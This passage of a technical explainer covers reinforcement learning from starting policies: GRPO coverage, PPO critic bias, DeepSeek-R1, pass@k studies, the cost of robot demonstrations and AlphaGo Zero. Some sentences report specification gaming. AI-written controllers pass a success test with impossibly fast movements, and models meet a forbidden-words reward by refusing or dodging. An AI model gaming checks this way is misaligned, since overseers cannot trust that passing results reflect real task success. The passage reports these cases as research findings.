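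Implementations usually limit how far one update can go. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) uses a version in which changing a token's probability by more than 20% in one round doesn't improve the training objective any further, and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting policy.

The group average replaces V. The algorithm computes it from the current model's answers to the prompt and discards it after the update, so the learner inherits no value estimates from the starting policy and doesn't bootstrap. An average over eight answers is noisy, but it estimates the right quantity, the current model's expected reward on that prompt.

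What remains is the coverage problem. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a problem the model always fails then adds nothing to the reward part of the update. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)⁸:

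| Chance that one answer is right | At least one right in 8 | At least one right in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3% |

If the model's chance p of solving a problem is 0.001, a group of eight answers is useful for training about once in 125 visits to the problem. The model can still improve on it indirectly, if practice on easier problems raises p. The model also learns little from problems it has mastered, because at p = 0.99 all eight answers are right 92% of the time.

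### What a critic brings back

PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, does use a critic. The critic estimates a value at every token, so in principle PPO can tell good steps from bad ones within an answer. But the critic can be wrong from the start. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve contest problems through long written reasoning.

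Practitioners commonly initialised the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. It gives low scores to unfinished text, so its estimate rises as the answer grows, and each new token appears to improve the answer. PPO credits each token with the sum of these apparent gains over the rest of the answer, with a weight that shrinks by a factor λ, usually 0.95, per token. If the estimate rises by 0.01 per token, a token with hundreds still to come gets an undeserved bonus of about 0.2, and a token with ten to come gets about 0.08. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias towards early tokens for making the model's answers much shorter as soon as training began and for lowering its test score.

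Yuan and colleagues' remedy starts with warming up the critic on the actual results of the frozen policy's answers. With λ = 0.95, a reward at the end of an answer reaches a token 100 places earlier at 0.6% of its size, and a token 1,000 places earlier gets practically nothing. They therefore train the critic on the full final reward (λ = 1), without bootstrapping, and keep λ = 0.95 for the policy.

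Yuan and colleagues tested this on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Plain PPO scored 5.6%, and GRPO scored 35.8%. PPO with a pretrained critic scored 29.4%, and adding the change to λ raised this to 41.9%. After 100 steps of training, critics warmed up for 50, 100 and 150 steps led to scores of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%, and they suspect that the critic overfitted during the longest warm-up. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up, keeps both the critic pretraining and the change to λ.

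This matches the earlier robot results, in which on-policy learners gained more from a pretrained critic than EXPO did.

### When the right answer never appears

Balbastre and colleagues measured how often poor coverage stops GRPO from learning at all. Their task was machine unlearning, which means deliberately removing knowledge from a model and is unrelated to the initial drop that some papers call "unlearning". They chose ten famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx, and trained a separate copy of the model for each. When asked about its assigned person, each copy should give useful information on the wider subject without revealing anything specific to that person. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

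An ordinary chat model simply answers the question, so its answers nearly all get the same low score. Cold starts began GRPO from such a model. For warm starts, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on example answers about neighbouring topics, and stopped once more than a tenth of its sampled answers earned full marks. They counted a run as learning if, during the first pass over the data, more than 5% of groups contained answers with different scores. The numbers of people, out of ten, for whom the model learned were:

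| Parameters (billions) | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 |

Larger models did worse from a cold start, apparently because they gave the direct answer more consistently. Even the one 3-billion-parameter cold start that counted as learning revealed specific facts in 98% of its answers to new questions, compared with a median of 2% for warm starts of that size. Fine-tuning on the examples was not enough by itself either, since the models still revealed specific facts in 55% to 98% of answers before GRPO, depending on size.

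In pilot runs with the two largest models and a simpler reward, groups of 16 and 32 did no better than groups of eight. That makes sense if the desired answer is extremely rare, since even a group of 32 would be unlikely to contain it.

Cold starts did learn when the model already satisfied the reward occasionally. With a reward that only required answers to avoid a list of forbidden words, all ten cold starts learned at each of the two smaller sizes, but mostly by refusing or dodging the question. Each condition had only one training run per person, so the exact counts could shift, but the gap between cold and warm starts is very large.

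In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) wanted the opposite, a model that refuses to discuss the chosen subject. Pretrained models refuse so rarely that the rewards were all negative, so they too began with supervised examples, in this case of refusals.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Supervised examples are less necessary when the pretrained model already succeeds fairly often. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without any example answers. Their reward checked only the final answer and the format. They suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

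The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. The starting score helps explain why this worked. If every problem had a 15.6% chance of success, about 74% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one right answer. The true share would differ because problems vary in difficulty, but the model clearly had successes to learn from.

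R1-Zero also had defects. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues therefore began with thousands of example answers in a conversational style, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a broader set of examples, and then applied reinforcement learning again. The scores at some of these stages were:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
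|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The final R1 was about level with R1-Zero on the AIME and behind it on the olympiad and science questions, but much better at programming and following instructions. So the examples were not needed for strong mathematics, and they seem to have helped mainly with other tasks. We can't tell from the table whether they held the mathematics back, because R1 also went through more stages with different data. For comparison, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier report on the same models, gives an AIME score of 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose chat model.

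### Does training go beyond what the base model could already produce?

A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find occasionally, rather than gaining new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which started a long dispute. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for starting models (which these papers call base models) and their trained versions.

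The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the score at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the score at 256 attempts fell.

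An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 1%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. At one attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5.5%. At 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%, while the trained model reaches only 50%. GRPO can produce this result because groups of attempts at B rarely include a correct one, and updates on A can eliminate B's rare solution.

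A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems that the models still solved. On a set of school word problems, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. A small KL penalty did not preserve the base model's variety. It left the score at one attempt about the same and made the score at 128 attempts much lower.

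Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what this kind of training can achieve. Their data support a narrower claim, because the bound depends on the number of attempts. As they acknowledge, even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right 70% of the time, so it produces the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model produces the whole solution in 67% of attempts, without adding any new steps. With 100 steps, the base model would succeed about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts, so in practice the trained model could do something that the base model couldn't. A learner can therefore far surpass its starting policy by reliably making choices that the policy made only sometimes.

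In most experiments from 2026, training on ordinary benchmark problems made models more reliable. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model solved 29 school word problems after training that it had failed before, but the untrained model could also solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The same experiments suggest that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

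*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the largest comparison, covers 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compares each with its starting model, all of which already produced long reasoning. A model can gain by finishing its answer before it hits a token limit, by being right more often once it finishes, or by solving problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Under tight limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score, and giving the starting model more tokens closed most of that gap. With enough tokens, the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model lost, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

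Yang then checked 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 successes disappeared when the models answered again, and 9 were differences in how the answer was written, which left 3 real ones. Yang also looked for the decisive step in the trained model's successes on problems the starting model solved only some of the time. All 26 such steps also appeared in the starting model's own answers, but in 17 cases the starting model stated the step in wrong answers and then failed to carry it through, as we would expect from the 20-step example.

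Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a trained model's choices can be worth more than its own pass@k score suggests. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its GRPO-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time, they used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model. The percentages of problems solved were:

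| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The combination kept nearly all the gain at one attempt and lost less variety, much as a small learned correction can improve a frozen robot policy. At 256 attempts, its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Because it runs both models at every token, it is a way to study training rather than a practical method.

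Copying the trained model's wording did not work as well. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also used "Wait" often, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed places cut its single-attempt score from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule can't imitate.

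These studies cover fairly small open models, and most use contest mathematics or similar problems with short, checkable answers. The strongest models of late 2026 solve far harder problems, so the results don't set a ceiling on what training from a language model can reach. They also can't show how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining, because most developers of the strongest models don't release the networks they started from. Yang also cites ProRL, a 2025 project that reported that much longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve. But in Yang's test of a later ProRL model, the whole gain on physics at the training limit came from finishing answers within that limit.

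Cai and colleagues widened that range by combining rewards with solutions from a stronger model. Their method first samples 256 answers to each problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never. It then fine-tunes the model on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and applies GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The procedure runs three times, measuring the model's abilities again in each round.

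Across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Like the warm start in Balbastre and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's solutions make successful answers common enough for GRPO to reinforce. Yue and colleagues similarly found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, widened the range of solvable problems when reinforcement learning alone did not.

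## Where do starting policies come from, and is an expert needed?

Cai and colleagues had a stronger language model to learn from. A team without one has to find or build its starting policy, usually from human demonstrations, a hand-written controller, the logs of a system in use, an earlier agent or a general pretrained model. The policy doesn't have to be an expert. One cloned from 20 demonstrations succeeded only 19% of the time but was good enough for a roll-in. Some learners have done without a starting policy in games where a random player sometimes wins.

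### Human demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. *HumanScale* (2026) puts even a low-cost robot station for this at about $20,000, and every new task adds labour costs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, estimated the labour in North America at about $290 per usable hour of recordings, with a range of $190 to $520 under other assumptions. A supplier in China quoted them about $117 an hour for the full service. At about 36 seconds per episode, 100 demonstrations would cost $286 at the North American rate or $116 at the supplier's.

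The time needed to collect a demonstration varies a lot. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), an operator needed about 48 seconds for each one, including resetting the scene, so 150 took two hours. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), 600 demonstrations took 64 person-hours, or 6.4 person-minutes each. Those demonstrations were longer, at 2.4 minutes on average, and the total includes preparation and breaks.

Filming people is faster than teleoperating a robot. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 214 human videos per person-hour, compared with 38 teleoperated demonstrations. Human video is also more plentiful. According to *HumanScale*, all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, roughly what a single laboratory holds privately, and one public collection of first-person video is several times larger. But videos contain no robot actions, so software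 has to infer them.

The operator's skill also matters. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares policies cloned from experienced and inexperienced operators who placed a square nut on a rod in simulation. Matching the success rate within 25 seconds took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced operators, and each took 1.93 times as long to record, so the total recording time was three times as long. Inexperienced operators therefore save money only if they earn less than a third of the experienced operators' hourly pay. These ratios apply to cloning. A learner that also receives rewards can correct some of an operator's bad habits, so weak demonstrations may be more useful to it.

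### Controllers written by engineers and by AI agents

A hand-written controller takes an engineer time to design and covers the situations the engineer foresaw. The controller doesn't have to be good. In the highway study, Zhang and colleagues chose a simple overtaking rule partly because it takes much less design work than an optimal controller. As for the alternatives, they point out that good driving data are expensive to collect and that a person who corrects the learner live has to supervise it throughout training.

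AI coding agents can now write such controllers. In DataFarm, a system by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, an agent receives a task description and one short recording of the robot in its workplace. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a controller. A separate agent writes the success test, which the first agent cannot read, so loopholes in the test are harder to exploit. The simulator then runs the controller from many starting positions, and a video model turns the simulated images into realistic camera footage.

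Building a controller cost $21 per task on average in fees for the agent, and setting up the footage cost another $5. Each further episode cost $0.80. For 100 episodes, this comes to $1.06 each, compared with $2.86 for North American teleoperation and $1.16 for the Chinese quote. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on 100 episodes of each of five tasks and tested it on a real two-armed robot. The numbers are successes in 100 attempts:

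| Training data | Original scene | New tablecloth and coloured light |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 84 | 46 |
| DataFarm, ordinary simulator images | 26 | 21 |
| DataFarm, realistic footage | 93 | 87 |

The two DataFarm rows use the same simulated movements, so the difference between them comes from the images. The lead of 93 over 84 could partly be luck, but the lead of 87 over 46 is too large for that. The realistic footage showed various table surfaces and lighting, but all the teleoperated episodes came from one scene. The surfaces and lighting in the test did not appear in the realistic footage.

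The method needs a simulator that can reproduce the skill, and it takes longer for harder tasks. *DREAM* (2026) uses a motion planner, which computes movements from a reconstruction of the scene. In 26 minutes, the planner produced 50 demonstrations of putting a block in a bowl. Demonstrations of packing fruit took 85 minutes, because the episodes were 2.7 times as long and the planner succeeded in only 62% of attempts, compared with 100% for the block. Software then generated more demonstrations from these, and the whole procedure became faster than teleoperation after 73 demonstrations for the block and 168 for the fruit.

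### Logs and earlier agents

Recordings of a system in use are a by-product of running it, so they cost little, but they usually belong to whoever runs the system. They cover its ordinary operation and few of the situations it avoids. In 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo's first policy on 30 million positions from an online Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time.

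The same logs were much less useful for training a critic. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so if a game lasts about 200 moves, 30 million positions contain only about 150,000 results. The critic memorised these results, and its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver, Huang and colleagues then had AlphaGo play itself and took one position from each of 30 million games, which gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234 on training and new positions respectively. A team that wants to learn values from its logs should therefore measure their size in episodes rather than recorded steps.

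An earlier agent is a cheap source of demonstrations if its task is close to the new one. *SUN* (2026) trains a controller for a task and then uses it as the demonstrator. Training cost an average of $6.95 across nine tasks. The controller became cheaper than a person paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations. Most employers would break even sooner because they pay more.

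### General pretrained models

A pretrained robot model covers many objects and movements, and its developer has already done most of the training. The model usually still needs demonstrations of the new task. The DataFarm experiments used 100 episodes per task, and in *Zetta-RSR*, π0.5 and a similar model, GR00T, started with 300 to 600. The robots can then collect much of the data themselves. With the adapted models, one person supervising four robots gathered 600 more episodes in six or seven hours, about a tenth of the labour the first 600 took.

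Anyone can download some language models and train them further, but the strongest ones are available only as paid services. A team can still train its own model on their answers, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers in Shanghai who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors.

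The US and Chinese governments are also in a public dispute over distillation. US accusations go back at least to April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models in violation of the developers' terms, though they called distillation in general a "legitimate and useful technique". One US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

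The agencies also advise US companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. A team that trains on a model's answers without permission may therefore be learning from answers that the developer has deliberately made worse.

### How to judge a candidate before training

The obvious check is to run the policy from the task's real starting positions and average its returns, but a short test is imprecise. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 attempts will often give a success rate anywhere between 30% and 70%. The result also applies only to the test conditions. For example, successes fell from 84 to 46 under a new tablecloth and light.

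The time limit also affects how much better clones of experienced operators appear to be. Guo and colleagues trained clones on 100 demonstrations each. Clones of inexperienced operators succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while clones of experienced operators succeeded 55% and 57% of the time. The clones of inexperienced operators were therefore mostly slow, not incapable, and a discounted reward favors finishing sooner. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting success at several time limits, or the number of successes per unit of time.

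A success rate also doesn't show how a policy succeeds. In one low-cost run of DataFarm, the agent's controllers passed the test with movements faster than the real robot's joints allow. A stronger policy can also be worse for some uses. AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy cloned from human games than with a version improved by reinforcement learning, which won more than 80% of its games against the clone. Silver, Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one. The stronger policy was, however, better for estimating values.

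A team can also record which states the candidate reaches. For the robot arm, this means counting separately how often the gripper gets above the block, closes around it and lifts it. These counts can show that a policy with a low return would still make a good guide for a roll-in. However, a short test can miss rare states.

A team cannot calculate the coverage constant C because nobody knows in advance which states the best policy visits. It can compare a candidate starting policy with episodes that are known to succeed, but this favours familiar solutions. If every known success grips the block from above, the comparison will not show that side grips are missing.

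The remaining check is to compare the policy's return with that of its training data, as Li and colleagues do to decide which to protect. This comparison misses a few excellent episodes in a poor dataset. It is also of little use if a team has deleted all failed demonstrations, because the recorded success rate is then 100% and almost any policy looks weaker than its data. Dong and colleagues note that data good enough to train a policy to nearly 100% success are rare.

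The average return of a dataset also doesn't predict what a clone will learn from it. A clone trained on 100 demonstrations, half from each group of operators, succeeded 47% of the time within a 100-second limit. Clones trained on either group alone did better, perhaps because the operators did the task in different ways. All these checks take little time compared with training, but only a short training run can show whether the learner improves on the candidate.

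### Learning without an expert

Some tasks have no expert. In one rocket-landing task, for example, the existing controller succeeded in 8% of attempts. In other tasks, the best people play well but far from perfectly. Go is the best-known example, because DeepMind built programs for it both with and without human games as a starting point.

AlphaGo improved its cloned policy through games against earlier versions of itself. Together with a critic and a search program, this policy beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

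In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then started from random weights and used no human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 possible continuations of the game. The simulations favor moves with a high estimated value, moves with a high probability from the network, and moves the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, p_search, which is usually much better than p.

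At the end of the game, the result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then minimises

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a p_{\text{search}}(a)\,\log p(a)+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search uses 40% of its simulations on it, training raises the 10% towards 40%, and the next search starts with a better guess. This process repeats policy improvement, with many steps of planning each time. The network learns values from games the improved player has just played, so no fixed teacher causes wrong-target bias.

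In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it later won a match against that version 100–0. The new program also had a better network, so this score doesn't measure the harm done by human data. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, a modern network design added over 600 points. Combining the policy and the critic in one network added about 600 more.

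Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This shows the limits of imitation alone. The imitation network had no further training by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether imitation is a good starting point.

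The closest test of the starting policy is the match against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but was first trained on human games. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. Master's human start may not be the reason it lost, because it also used hand-made descriptions of the board and a hand-made policy for playing out games, and no experiment in the paper changed only the starting weights. Still, the match shows that a learner can surpass the best human-based programs without an expert. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard sequences of human play and later preferred variations that professionals had not known.

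Go is unusually well suited to starting from a random policy. The rules are exact, so the program can calculate the position after any sequence of moves and determine the winner. Games can also be simulated quickly, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 per second. In self-play, one side wins even when both play randomly, so the network can learn from the first game, and its opponent improves at the same pace. A robot hand that starts with random movements and has to open a door may never receive a reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to two more games with exact rules. Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a network that had learned from human text.

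A robot has none of these advantages. At 48 seconds per attempt, one robot would need about seven and a half years without a break to make 4.9 million attempts. It also can't return to exactly the same state 1,600 times to compare possible next moves. A simulator can, but it only approximates friction and soft materials. DataFarm therefore tests whether its simulator can reproduce a skill, such as handling cloth, before an agent writes a controller for that skill.

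In driving, other road users don't follow a complete set of rules, and a trip has no winner. A learner that practises only with copies of itself may adopt habits that human drivers don't expect. In medicine, no simulator of a patient is exact, results can take months or years, and doctors cannot try random treatments on patients until one works. The natural starting policy is current medical practice, despite its flaws, and a method such as SPIBB can limit how far the learner departs from it.
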